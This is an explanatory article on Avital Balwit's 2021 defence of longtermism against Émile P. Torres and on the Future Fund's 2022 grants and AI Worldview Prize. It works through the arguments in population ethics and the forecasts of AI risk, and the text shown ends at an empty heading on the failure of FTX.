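# Avital Balwit on longtermism and the future with AI: essays, posts and talks, 2021 to 2026

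## Longtermism, its critics in 2021, and Balwit's published record

Avital Balwit writes essays on artificial intelligence and the long-term future, and is chief of staff to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In December 2021 she published a long defence of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Longtermism developed within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Balwit was responding to two magazine essays by Émile P. Torres, a philosopher then publishing as Phil Torres, who had come to think longtermism was dangerous. Her later essays mostly concern a nearer future, in which AI becomes better than people at the work they take pride in.

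### Balwit's posts and public writing

Critics have held Balwit's employers against her. She was a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute when she wrote the defence. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose papers Torres attacked most, founded that institute, and Torres called this a conflict of interest. In 2022 she moved to the Future Fund, which gave grants to longtermist projects, and signed several of its posts. She had become Amodei's chief of staff by 2024 and still held the job in May 2026. She has therefore written about longtermism while working for longtermist institutions and about AI while working for an AI developer. That is a reason to check her factual claims on both subjects, but it doesn't determine whether her arguments are good.

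Her main public writing and talks on these subjects are:

- 2021: *Truthful AI*, a paper on standards of honesty for AI systems. Joint.
- 13 December 2021: *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Sole.
- 2022: posts for the Future Fund. Joint.
- 2024: *My Last Five Years of Work*, in the magazine Palladium. Sole.
- 2025: an essay in The Free Press with the economist Tyler Cowen, and a broadcast conversation with him. Joint.
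- May 2026: *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, in The Free Press, on the running joke that AI researchers are "building God". Sole.

The 2021 post was meant for outsiders. Balwit explained on the forum that several people outside the movement had asked her about Torres's essays and she had no great response to point them to.

### Longtermism and its terms

The EA Forum's reference entry *Longtermism* breaks the view into three claims. The first is that future people matter morally. The second is that the vast majority of people who ever live will live in the future, unless intelligent life from Earth dies out early. The third is that people alive today can predictably influence whether those future people exist and how well their lives go.

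Torres agreed with the first claim, writing that we ought to care equally about people whenever they exist. On the second, Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* says that humanity would have hundreds of thousands of years left if it lasted as long as a typical species, and that Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions. Most of the practical difficulty lies in the third. However many people will live in the future, their numbers give us no reason to do anything in particular unless we can tell which acts would help them, and most of what anyone does today has no foreseeable effect on the year 5000.

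The third claim also has two parts. In her own statement of the premises, Balwit mentions only how well or poorly future lives go. The EA Forum entry adds whether those people exist at all. Someone who worries about leaving nuclear waste to their descendants accepts the first part, but can still deny that it is wrong not to have descendants. Torres held roughly that position, and much of the dispute is about it.

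Strong longtermism, introduced by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, is the more demanding view that effects on the far future are the most important consideration in our most important choices. In the forum's wording, positively influencing the long-term future is *the* key moral priority of our time under strong longtermism, and *a* key priority under plain longtermism. The two views differ much more in practice than this wording suggests. In a passage that Torres quoted, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that we can often begin by ignoring an action's effects over its first 100 or even 1,000 years, and treat short-run effects as "little more than tie-breakers". A plain longtermist can put most public money into present needs and still think the long-term future gets too little. Balwit set out to defend the plain view, while Torres drew mostly on authors who had argued for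 the strong one or come close to it, which is one reason their arguments so often address different views.

An existential risk is a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, either through extinction or through a permanently worse state. Bostrom coined the term in 2002. Besides extinction, longtermists worry about lock-in, a state of the world that later generations cannot reverse. The usual example is a global tyranny with surveillance so effective that nobody ever breaks free of it. Longtermists focus on these risks partly because their long-term effects are easier to predict. Nobody can predict how a change in the tax code will affect people in the year 3000, but if humanity dies out this century, nobody will be alive then.

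Longtermists usually use expected value to judge how much it is worth to make such an outcome slightly less likely. Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, then summed. How each outcome is valued depends on population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people there will be. On the total view, an outcome is better the more total wellbeing it contains, so adding happy lives adds value. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway.

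In a world of ten people, each with a wellbeing of 8, total wellbeing is 80. If a policy would add five people with a wellbeing of 6 each and leave the original ten as they are, the total would rise to 110, so on the total view the policy makes the world better by 30. On a person-affecting view, rejecting the policy is no worse, because the original ten lose nothing and the other five never exist to lose anything. If the policy also lowers the wellbeing of each of the original ten by 1, the total is 70 + 30 = 100, which is still more than 80, so the policy is still an improvement on the total view. On a person-affecting view it is now a change for the worse, because the original ten are worse off and the five extra lives don't make up for that.

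Extinction is the most extreme version of this case. On both views, the deaths of everyone alive would be a catastrophe. Only on the total view is the absence of everyone who would have lived afterwards a further loss, and it is by far the larger one by number of people. A person-affecting view can still support work against lock-in, since a tyranny makes life worse for people who are going to live under it. But over a few centuries, different policies lead to different people being born, so it's hard to identify many distant individuals who will exist whichever policy is chosen.

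### Torres's two essays

Torres published *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in the magazine Current Affairs in July 2021, and a fuller essay in Aeon that October. Torres had previously spent some months as a visitor at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and had self-published a short critique of longtermism. Torres encouraged people to care about the long term but told them "don't be a longtermist".

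The Current Affairs essay opens with climate change. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on existential risk, had told CNBC in 2020 that climate change would not be an existential risk without a runaway scenario, in which warming amplifies itself, as probably happened on Venus. Torres agreed that this was unlikely, but objected to the consequences of ranking problems by whether they are existential. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, put the chance of existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from superintelligent machines. Torres argued that such a ranking gives much lower priority to lethal heatwaves and the possible displacement of 18 million people in Bangladesh. Torres found the same attitude in Bostrom, who had written that the worst disasters in history, from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, were "mere ripples on the surface of the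 great sea of life", and had warned against wasting money on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy".

Torres's best illustration uses a figure from Greaves and MacAskill. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) has an expected value of 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶ lives. Torres imagined the two philosophers in front of two buttons. One button saves a million living people, and the other very slightly raises the probability that those 10¹⁴ people come to exist. Torres said that, on their view, they would have to flip a coin.

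The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on population ethics. Nearly 8 billion people were alive in 2021, so a cut of 10⁻⁸ in the risk of extinction saves about 80 of them in expectation. On a person-affecting view, the choice is therefore between a million lives and 80, and saving the million is clearly better. Someone who holds the total view can also reject the second button by refusing to base the decision on a probability of one in a hundred million. The example is therefore a serious problem for anyone who combines the total view with plain expected value and puts no limits on either. Balwit later disputed how many longtermists fit that description.

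Torres also singled out a passage from the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later oversaw grants to the Future of Humanity Institute. Beckstead reasoned that richer countries innovate more and have more productive workers, so saving a life there may have larger ripple effects. He concluded that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country seemed "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country. Torres connected this with what the scholar Frances Lee Ansley calls white supremacy. Beckstead's claim was about knock-on effects, and the quoted passage grants that the lives count about equally by ordinary humanitarian standards, which answers a charge that he thought some people worth less. But it doesn't fully answer Torres, who also objected that a method based only on ripple effects will favour whoever is already rich, and that many poor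 countries are poor because of what colonial powers did to them.

Torres then moved from neglect to active harm. If a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth as much as millions of living people, a political leader who believed this might sacrifice the millions. Torres took the worry from Olle Häggström, a Swedish scholar otherwise favourable to longtermism, but went much further, writing that longtermism contained all the ingredients of a "genocidal catastrophe". In support, Torres pointed out that Bostrom had argued for keeping preemptive violence and a global surveillance system available as options. The Current Affairs essay also reported that some longtermists had recently proposed constraints on what anyone may do for the sake of the far future. It names no atrocity that a longtermist had committed or planned. Its argument is about what the reasoning would permit, and is a fair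 one to make against a purely maximising theory, whether or not anyone has acted on it. The concern was urgent partly because longtermism had rich supporters. Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, and Torres thought rich men liked longtermism because it excused them from worrying about poverty and made them feel morally better for it.

Torres also accused the movement of punishing dissent. Three colleagues had withdrawn from joint work with Torres, who said longtermists had pressured them. Torres reported hearing several dozen similar stories, but most are anonymous, which makes the accusation hard to assess. Evidence from the EA Forum is mixed. A September 2021 post titled *Why I am probably not a longtermist* has 270 points in the forum's listing, slightly more than the 249 for Balwit's defence, so readers there rewarded some criticism.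 Yet when Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp described how hard it had been to write a critical paper on the field, Balwit called it the best criticism she had read and said she wished they "had been met with more support".

The Aeon essay criticises the word "potential". In passages quoted in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Torres divides humanity's long-term potential into three components: transhumanism (the project of improving human beings by technology), space expansionism, and a moral view "closely associated with what philosophers call 'total utilitarianism'". Utilitarianism is the theory that we should bring about as much wellbeing as possible, and total utilitarianism combines it with the total view. A longer list in Current Affairs in July also included the subjugation of nature and the maximising of economic productivity. Both accounts end with a huge population of conscious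 beings living inside computer simulations. Torres cited an estimate from Greaves and MacAskill of 10⁴⁵ digital beings if humanity settles the Milky Way, and one from Bostrom of 10⁵⁸ simulated people.

A longtermist could give up the assumptions about space and simulated minds and keep nearly the whole argument for putting extinction first. Those assumptions push the totals to 10⁴⁵ and beyond, which many readers will find absurd, but the example of the two buttons used only 10¹⁴, and the tiny cut in risk was still equal to a million lives. Giving up the total view weakens the argument far more, because the million then shrinks to 80. Even if Torres was wrong that longtermists must be transhumanists, the part of the charge about total utilitarianism would still need an answer.

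Torres's last charge in Aeon was that longtermism is self-defeating. Longtermists want humanity to survive and reach its potential, and Torres thought they favoured advanced technology as the way to do it. Torres wrote that technology is "far more likely to cause our extinction" early than to save us from some remote natural end. Longtermists accept much of this. Ord, himself a longtermist, put the risk from superintelligent machines at 1 in 10, a hundred times his figure for climate change. They are hopeful because, as Torres reported in the July essay, they think a superintelligence with the right goals would help control the other risks. Tallinn had said that if people really get AI right, the other risks become "much more manageable". The strength of the charge depends on the odds of getting AI right the first time, and on whether a given longtermist is hurrying the technology along.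 It is strong against someone who speeds AI up in the hope that the safe kind arrives first, but much weaker against someone who would slow it down if they could, as Balwit later replied many longtermists would.

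## Balwit's defence of longtermism, December 2021, and the replies

Torres answered Balwit in January 2022 with *A Harmful Idea*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site that shares many readers with the EA Forum. Torres copied her text and commented between the paragraphs, but stopped after her section on humanity's potential and left the rest for later. Torres therefore replied in detail on quotation, climate change and people who are never born. The replies on priorities, harm and technology come mostly from forum readers, or from people who had argued with Torres before Balwit did.

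Some readers doubted that Torres's essays deserved so long an answer. The forum listed *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* as a 43-minute read, and one reader suggested that a thousand or two words on the worst misrepresentations would have been enough. Others explained that academic colleagues and members of local groups had read Torres and come away worried, and the reader conceded the point. Commenters then disagreed about whether Balwit should adapt the post for Aeon or Current Affairs. Some feared that a direct reply there would send Torres new readers. One longtermist thought this looked like hiding criticism because the stakes were enormous, which was the reasoning Torres had objected to. Balwit later posted a link on the forum to Torres's reply, since Torres was not there to do it. She said she wasn't endorsing it but thought people should get a chance to respond.

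### Quotation out of context

Torres had quoted Bostrom as writing that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", but left out the sentence's opening words, "For standard utilitarians". The omission makes Bostrom seem to be giving everyone advice, when he was describing what follows from a theory. Balwit added that Bostrom isn't a consequentialist, someone who judges acts only by their consequences, though Torres couldn't find him saying so in the papers Balwit cited.

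Torres replied that the target was the view Bostrom had set out, whoever held it, and that the philosopher Peter Singer also writes of "Bostrom's view" in this way. That is a fair way to criticise a philosophical position, but it doesn't justify leaving out the words. Readers who aren't utilitarians need them to see that the conclusion may not apply to them.

Balwit's next example works less well. Bostrom called a disaster that humanity could recover from "a small misstep for mankind", and Torres omitted the next line, in which Bostrom says that perhaps we should view both this and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Balwit concluded that the comparison makes the existential catastrophe more important without making the recoverable disaster less so. Torres answered that the words "unimaginably bad" have almost no effect on Bostrom's argument, while the ranking has a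 large one. Torres is right when the budget is fixed. If a donor's next dollar always does more good against the larger catastrophe, the smaller one gets nothing, however bad everyone agrees it is.

Balwit pointed out that Beckstead's passage about saving lives in rich countries was three sentences that Torres had taken from a 198-page thesis. She also noted that, while writing the thesis, Beckstead was living on about $20,000 a year, giving thousands of dollars to work on global poverty, and serving on the board of Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. Torres was glad to hear this but had been criticising an idea, not Beckstead's conduct. Torres argued by analogy that a theory that tells us to kill babies is wrong even if there is always some practical reason not to.

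Balwit's better argument is that Beckstead's claim holds only "all else being equal", and all else is not equal because donations go further in poor countries. If saving a life costs 100 times as much in a rich country, Beckstead's reasoning favours spending the money there only if each life saved has more than 100 times the value for the future. The passage therefore doesn't support moving aid out of poor countries today. But this argument protects the poor only because they are cheaper to save, and Torres can still object that poor people's claim to help shouldn't depend on price.

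Haydn Belfield (2021) replied to an earlier short book by Torres nine months before Balwit's defence, and conceded more than she did. In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Belfield wrote that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" and that newer versions of longtermism, above all Ord's, avoid them. This position is easier to hold because it doesn't require defending everything Bostrom wrote.

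### Climate change and the next dollar

Balwit separated three questions about climate change. The first was whether longtermists care about it, the second whether it makes extinction or permanent collapse more likely, and the third whether to call it an existential risk. She said that longtermists do care, and had helped to raise millions for climate charities. They disagree on the second question. Warming might make a war between great powers more likely, slow technological progress, or make it harder for civilisation to recover from some other collapse. The answer to the third question follows from the answer to the second and the definition of existential risk. She wrote that withholding the label does not mean dismissing the harm, just as calling one crime a genocide and another a murder does not imply being fine with murder.

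Torres denied saying that longtermists don't care, and objected to the definition and again to what people do with the ranking. Balwit had therefore spent much of this section on a claim Torres did not make. The argument over tone continued without her. Torres later wrote that longtermist writing leaves readers with a rosy picture of the climate crisis. A rebuttal in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) quoted the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, one of Torres's own sources, as warning that climate change could "destabilise society" and "put millions into poverty". The philosopher Alice Crary (2023) restated the deeper objection that longtermists let the sheer number of possible future people overshadow present moral problems.

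Balwit answers that objection by considering where an extra dollar does the most good. Effective altruists compare problems by importance (how many lives are at stake), neglectedness (how little others already spend) and tractability (how much progress is possible). By her 2021 figures, longtermist causes received about $200 million a year, while the world spent about $60 billion on ice cream. Climate work received $5–9 billion a year from philanthropists and hundreds of billions more from governments and companies.

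An extra $10 million would have raised longtermist spending by 5% and climate philanthropy by 0.1% to 0.2%. If a given percentage increase does equal good in both fields, the money does 25 to 45 times as much good when spent on longtermist work. A longtermist can accept this and still believe that society should spend much more on the climate, as Balwit thought almost all longtermists did. She was asking what a small group should do with its own money, but many of Torres's quotations read as if the question were what the whole world should do.

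The figures aren't quite comparable, though. Her $200 million seems to cover only money from longtermist donors, so it leaves out most of what governments spend on vaccines and arms control. Balwit also reported that philanthropists had committed about $20 billion to longtermist ideas, a hundred years' worth at the 2021 rate. As they spend it, these ideas become less neglected and the case for giving another dollar weakens. The argument also doesn't address Torres's worry about heads of government, who do decide where society's resources go.

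### People who are never born

Balwit thought Torres had made "potential" sound mystical. To her, it means the billions of people who could exist and enjoy their lives. She borrowed the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. About 80 million people would survive the first war and might slowly rebuild, so that the world might be full of people again in a few thousand years, whereas the second would end humanity permanently. If we count only the people alive at the time, the second war is about 1% worse. On the total view, the loss also includes all the later generations who would never exist.

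In her other example, nobody is killed, but everyone on Earth discovers that they are sterile. People who wanted children would suffer, and Balwit thought there would be "some additional badness" because nobody would be around to experience the good things in life. Torres answered, "No, there wouldn't", and gave the example of Jack, a person who could have been born twenty years ago but wasn't. Torres asked whether anyone mourns Jack, who isn't suffering because he doesn't exist.

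Torres also imagined Joey, who hides a bomb that will kill a million people in 1,000 years, and Suzy, whose invention will prevent a million births at the same date. If the lost wellbeing is equal, the two acts are equally bad under a theory that only adds up wellbeing. Torres thought it might be permissible, in extreme and unrealistic conditions, to torture Joey to stop him, but never permissible to torture Suzy.

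Most people will probably agree with Torres about Suzy, but this shows only that killing is worse than preventing a birth. It could be much worse even if missing births also matter. Balwit's sterility example is weak too, because it is hard to judge the absence of the unborn separately from the thought of the last generation growing old with nobody to look after them. Two cases in her notes, an asteroid due in 200 years and leaking nuclear waste, don't help her here either, because those disasters would harm people who will exist, and Torres already cared about those people.

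In the forum comments, David Mathers called it a very strong objection that saving a life is "just obviously more important" than creating one. The force of the objection depends on how much more important saving a life is. Suppose creating a happy life is worth a thousandth of saving one. In Torres's example of the two buttons, the tiny cut in extinction risk is then worth 1,000 lives instead of a million, so saving the million living people is clearly better. But a cut of one full percentage point would still be worth 10¹⁴ × 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁹ lives. A large discount therefore defeats arguments that rely on minute probabilities, but not those that rely on substantial ones. Defeating those as well, on these numbers, requires accepting Torres's view that a life never begun is no loss at all.

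Readers also disagreed about whether Balwit had read Torres correctly. She wrote that Torres thinks all longtermists are utilitarians, and that this is false, since neither she nor Bostrom is one. A reader pointed out that Torres had called the effective altruism movement "deeply utilitarian, at least in practice", and had predicted that longtermists would respond by naming the exceptions. On this point the reader was right. (Torres had also claimed that early members seriously considered the name "effective utilitarian community". A commenter who had been one of them denied it.)

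Balwit's more general claim, that longtermism doesn't require the total view, still holds. Another commenter gave two ways to be a longtermist without holding that view. One is a "wide" person-affecting view, which compares how well off people will be in each future, even if they are different people, and so supports work against lock-in. The other is moral uncertainty: someone unsure which moral theory is true may find that the total view dominates their decisions because so much is at stake if it is correct. Belfield added that Ord also defends longtermism from conservatism, virtue ethics and obligations to the past. However, kbog had granted in *Response to recent criticisms of EA "longtermist" thinking* (2020) that Bostrom's position needs "some sort of value aggregation" in which the future counts as extremely valuable compared with the present.

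The critical reader's best reply was that, in practice, most longtermists prioritise preventing extinction, and the popular defences of that priority appeal to the future lives extinction would prevent. Someone who works against extinction only because of the deaths it involves shares the longtermists' priority but not their reasons for it.

That shared priority may still matter a lot. Balwit mentioned that the risk over the next few decades might be high enough to justify the work for the sake of people alive now. Torres's reply supports her by putting the chance of human extinction this century at perhaps 15 to 25%. Lowering a 15% risk by a hundredth of itself, or 0.15 percentage points, is equivalent to saving up to 12 million lives in a population of 8 billion (fewer in practice, since some people would die of other causes first). Torres could therefore support a great deal of work on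 preventing extinction without giving any weight to the unborn.

A later challenge is about how many future people there will be, not whether they count. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, summarised the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that longtermists badly overestimate the number, partly because preventing one extinction event does not prevent later ones. If the extinction risk stayed at one in six every century, humanity could expect to survive about five more centuries. Removing all of this century's risk would raise that to about six. Balwit's picture of a world that repopulates and lasts for ages therefore depends on the risk falling a long way and staying low.

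### Harm for the sake of the future

Torres's Aeon essay had used a thought experiment from Häggström. The head of the CIA tells the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. If 10¹⁴ people are still to be born, that chance amounts to an expected loss of 100 million lives, more than Germany's population of about 83 million. A president who relied on this calculation might therefore bomb the whole country.

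Balwit made several replies, but few would stop this president. She said that longtermists are unusually careful people, many of whom give to charity or avoid meat out of concern for animals. That is evidence about who had joined by 2021, but not about what the theory permits, and it wouldn't hold for politicians who took up the idea later. Her claim also looked weaker after the fraud at the crypto exchange FTX, though a commenter on *Structural flaws in the EA movement* recalled that forum members had felt betrayed by the fraud and heavily criticised it. Balwit also said that longtermism doesn't recommend an act that would damage the long-term future if there are better options. That is a reason not to bomb Germany, because doing so could start a wider nuclear war, but it makes the refusal depend on a forecast.

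She had two stronger replies. The first was that longtermists had already warned against following expected value wherever it leads. Bostrom had done so early, and several papers treat fanaticism, the willingness to let tiny chances of enormous value outweigh near-certain goods, as a serious problem. A longtermist who ignores chances as small as one in a million can reject the president's calculation from within the theory. Balwit didn't say which limit longtermists should adopt, though, and the warnings alone don't supply one. She also noted that Häggström resented Torres's use of his passage because it made him look like an opponent.

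The second was moral uncertainty, which means taking several ethical theories into account when acting, because any of them might be right. Whether this restrains anyone depends on how they combine the theories. Suppose someone gives the total view a 10% chance of being true, and can either save a million living people or cut the risk of extinction by one in a million. On the total view the cut is worth 100 million lives, or ten million after multiplying by 10%. If they weight each theory by its probability and add up the results, they will choose the cut, although they are 90% sure that the view recommending it is false. The forum commenter had offered the same reasoning as a way into longtermism. Balwit seems to have had a stricter rule in mind, because she wrote of avoiding extreme actions that aren't "robustly good" on several views. That rule would protect the Germans, since most moral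 theories forbid killing them.

Belfield called the charge of justifying mass murder a classic objection to every form of consequentialism, and thought it lost some force because longtermists needn't be utilitarians. This seems right, and it suggests that limits on what longtermists may do to other people for the sake of the future have to come from their other moral beliefs. Longtermism, as Balwit defined it, is only a claim about how much the future matters. A non-utilitarian longtermist like Balwit can also believe in rights, and so have a reason to refuse to harm people that doesn't depend on calculating the benefits to the future.

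### Technology and the choices of later generations

Balwit also responded to the charge that longtermism defeats itself by promoting dangerous technology. She argued that longtermists can't stop technological progress on their own, so they try to steer it by speeding up safe and defensive technologies and delaying dangerous ones. They call this differential technological development. Her examples included working with the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, and campaigning against "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make pathogens deadlier or more infectious.

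The reply rests on the assumption that technology is hard to stop. Belfield, who made the same case, admitted that this can reasonably be questioned, especially in the strong form that people will invent any technology they can. Balwit's biological example also weakens the strong form, since campaigners in that field want to prevent a whole line of research. She gave reason to doubt only that technology in general could be halted. Commenters on the 2021 forum post *The Phil Torres essay in Aeon attacking longtermism might be good* discussed what alternative Torres would offer, and one thought Torres's position probably implied shrinking the economy, which most people, especially in poorer countries, would reject.

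Balwit also denied that longtermists have a particular future in mind. Torres had quoted Bostrom on the "permanent foreclosure" of transforming human nature, and Ord on "forever preserving humanity as it is now". Balwit thought the important words were "permanent" and "forever". On her reading, both men wanted to keep the choice open, and Ord had proposed a "long reflection", a period in which humanity works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. Torres thought the long reflection was one of the silliest ideas in the literature. Torres also imagined people living happily in small green communities for the rest of Earth's history without developing more advanced technology, and said longtermists would have to class this as an existential catastrophe.

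That may well be so on Bostrom's early definition, which Torres traced to his transhumanism, but it need not be on Ord's. Belfield wrote that if humanity reflected and then chose never to leave Earth or become posthuman, longtermists wouldn't necessarily see its potential as destroyed, only as used in one way among others. Balwit's version is closer to Ord's, and the kittens are no problem for it as long as the villagers' descendants can change their minds. But a wish to let later generations choose doesn't explain why there should be later generations, since people who are never born don't lose a choice. For that part of her case, Balwit still needs the claim about sterility that Torres rejected.

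Balwit ended her defence by saying that Torres, who cares about the long term and fears extinction, is really a longtermist. In reply, Torres accepted the label at one point, for a milder kind of longtermism, and refused it at another.

### Later use of the post

LessWrong users voted Torres's reply down to −41 points and discussed it little. A reader who found it nine months later thought this reception lent some support to Torres's complaints about how critics were treated, but also thought the reply's tone had put people off. Other forum writers kept linking to Balwit's post, including in a long May 2024 piece about Torres's conduct.

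In March 2026 an academic critic of the movement linked to Balwit's post in *Getting it right*, part of a series on what effective altruists do well. The critic argued that people reason poorly alone and better in diverse groups where they can disagree in public, and praised effective altruists for answering critics, including Torres, at length. Balwit's post is a fair example of that effort, as is her decision to link to Torres's reply. The exchange was less successful as a debate, because the reply addressed only about half of her post and much of the most careful argument about population ethics took place among forum readers, without Torres.

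## The Future Fund's posts of 2022 and the collapse of its funder

A few months after publishing her defence, Balwit was helping the Future Fund give money to longtermist projects. The fund was part of the charitable foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and its money came from the exchange's founders, mainly Sam Bankman-Fried. The EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry lists five people who ran it: Balwit, MacAskill, Beckstead (whose thesis Torres had attacked), Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ketan Ramakrishnan. The fund opened in February 2022, before Balwit joined, and shut that November. The team wrote its posts jointly, so we can't tell from them which ideas were hers.

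### What the fund paid for

By mid-June 2022 the Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. The previous December, Balwit had estimated all longtermist spending at roughly $200 million a year, and this new funder alone was spending at about twice that rate. About a quarter of the money, $34 million, went to effective altruism. Another $30 million went to preventing or recovering from pandemics and other catastrophes, and $20 million went to AI. The grants included $1.2 million for SecureBio, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and $5 million for a fellowship for talented high-school students.

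The team's main aim that year was to find ways of giving out large sums quickly. It gave more than 100 outsiders budgets between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and usually checked the grants they recommended within 72 hours. One of them found a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended a grant. The fund approved it within a day, and the student turned down a law firm to work on biosecurity. The team also invited applications from the public, but this took more than twice as much staff time per dollar. It funded 69 of over 1,700 applicants, and fewer new founders applied than it had hoped.

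The team's early impression was that the outsiders' grants were about as good as its own. It planned to estimate cost-effectiveness more thoroughly later in the year.

### Balwit on blog prizes and on critics

In March 2022, *We're announcing a $100,000 blog prize* (Whitaker, 2022) announced up to five awards of $100,000 each for the best new and recent blogs on effective altruism and longtermism. The idea came from a prize run by Tyler Cowen, an economist who later wrote with Balwit. Whitaker named Balwit as one of four judges, and the Future Fund provided $900,000.

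When a newcomer to the forum was surprised by the amount, Balwit passed on Whitaker's calculation. If 100 people entered and five won, the $500,000 in prizes would average $5,000 per entrant for a year of part-time work. She added her own argument that "good ideas change the world, or could possibly save it," and supported it with a passage from the physicist David Deutsch about people who died of cholera within sight of hearths where they could have boiled their water, because they didn't know that boiling it would save them.

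Deutsch's example shows that knowledge can be worth far more than $100,000, but not that one prize of that size produces more knowledge than several smaller ones would. One forum reader thought $15,000 would have been nearly as good an incentive, while another said the larger sum had made them think seriously about starting a blog. The average is also misleading, since at least 95 of the 100 entrants would get nothing. That favours people who can afford to write for a year without pay.

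Balwit's praise for Cremer and Kemp's *Democratising Risk* (2021) looks more significant after FTX's collapse. The paper criticised the methods of existential risk research and said the field built a particular set of moral values into its account of the risks. In the forum post announcing the paper, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared offending funders. She wanted effective altruism to rely less on money from tech billionaires, give more people control over funding, pay for critical work and protect whistle-blowers. Balwit said she would recommend the paper to people looking for criticism, and hoped the community would learn from the post.

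In reply, MacAskill offered to fund more criticism, and Beckstead said that criticism like this wouldn't count against anyone in his funding decisions. Within months both were running the Future Fund. The fund acted on some of Cremer's requests by giving $100,000 for a contest for critiques of effective altruism and letting outsiders choose grants. But it also made the movement depend much more on one billionaire.

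### The AI Worldview Prize

In September 2022 the team offered money to anyone who could change its mind about AI. Beckstead explained in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the fund's interest in AI rested on judgements that few people had examined properly. The worry about AI might be a "misguided sideshow", might deserve even more money, or might be broadly right but aimed at the wrong problems. The answer could change how the fund spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

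The contest was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. As an economic test for AGI, the team asked entrants to imagine that, for any job a person can do, some computer program could do it for $25 an hour or less. AGI would count as developed once AI had changed the world as profoundly as such programs would, even if a few jobs still needed people. The team defined a catastrophe as humanity going extinct or losing most of its future potential because it had lost control of AGI.

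| Question | Stated probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if AGI is developed by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

These were Beckstead's own probabilities, not necessarily the team's, so they can't be attributed to Balwit. He meant them as fair betting odds and said they did not come from a detailed statistical model.

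Entrants could still win without changing any of the fund's numbers. The fund offered $200,000 for a new standard reference on any of the questions and the same for a standard critique of its position. It also promised at least $50,000 to each of the three most informative entries and $15,000 to each of at least three more. Because the fund was judging arguments against its own beliefs, it arranged for a separate panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, to look at some entries. If the panel thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, that entrant would get at least $200,000.

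The overall risk is the chance of AGI multiplied by the chance of catastrophe given AGI. For AGI by 2043, this is 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, or a 3% chance that AGI arrives by 2043 and humanity at some point, possibly after 2043, loses control of it. The calculation assumes that the 15%, which Beckstead gave for AGI by 2070, applies equally to AGI that comes early. Early AGI might be more dangerous because people would have had less time to prepare.

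Beckstead gave no probability for AGI by 2070, but one can be estimated from the rest of his forecast. He thought AGI was about twice as likely to arrive in a given year around 2022 as in one at the end of the century. If the yearly chance falls in a straight line and adds up to 60% by 2100, it starts at about 1.04% in 2022 and ends at about 0.52%. The total is then just under 20% by 2043, which matches his stated figure, and about 41% by 2070. The overall risk from AGI developed by 2070 is therefore 0.41 × 0.15, or about 6%. An entrant who persuaded him to lower the 15% to 7% would have cut this risk to about 3%, and one who persuaded him to raise it to 35% would have increased the risk to just over 14%.

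A 6% risk is far larger than the probabilities in Torres's example of the two buttons. But the value of a grant depends on how much it lowers the risk, and the contest had no question about that. One forum reader pointed out that a tenfold increase in the estimated cost of solving the problem would affect the value of the fund's AI grants as much as cutting the 15% to 1.5%, and would probably be much easier to argue for. The reader also noted that nobody could win a large prize by showing that the fund was working on the wrong part of the AI problem, although the team had named this as a way it might be wrong. The fund replied that it had started with questions it could judge fairly cleanly. That was reasonable for a first contest, but it left out some of what the team most needed to know.

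Several readers thought the probabilities were too low. One argued that the chance of AGI by 2043 should be at least 50%. Another complained that Beckstead hadn't explained his reasons fully enough for anyone to refute them, and feared that the fund would take a lack of winners as evidence that it was right.

After FTX failed, Beckstead wrote that the Future Fund was very unlikely to pay any of the contest's prizes. Open Philanthropy, the movement's other large funder, announced a separate contest so that entrants' work wouldn't go to waste (Open Philanthropy, 2022). It offered a total of $225,000 for six winning entries, less than half of one of the Future Fund's $500,000 prizes, and later chose the winners (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

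Nobody can score the 20% forecast for 2043 yet, and AI has not transformed the economy as the fund's definition requires. But AI has improved so quickly since 2022 that 20% now looks low, as some readers said at the time. Faster progress doesn't show whether the 15% was also too low, because that figure is about what happens once AGI exists.

### The failure of FTX

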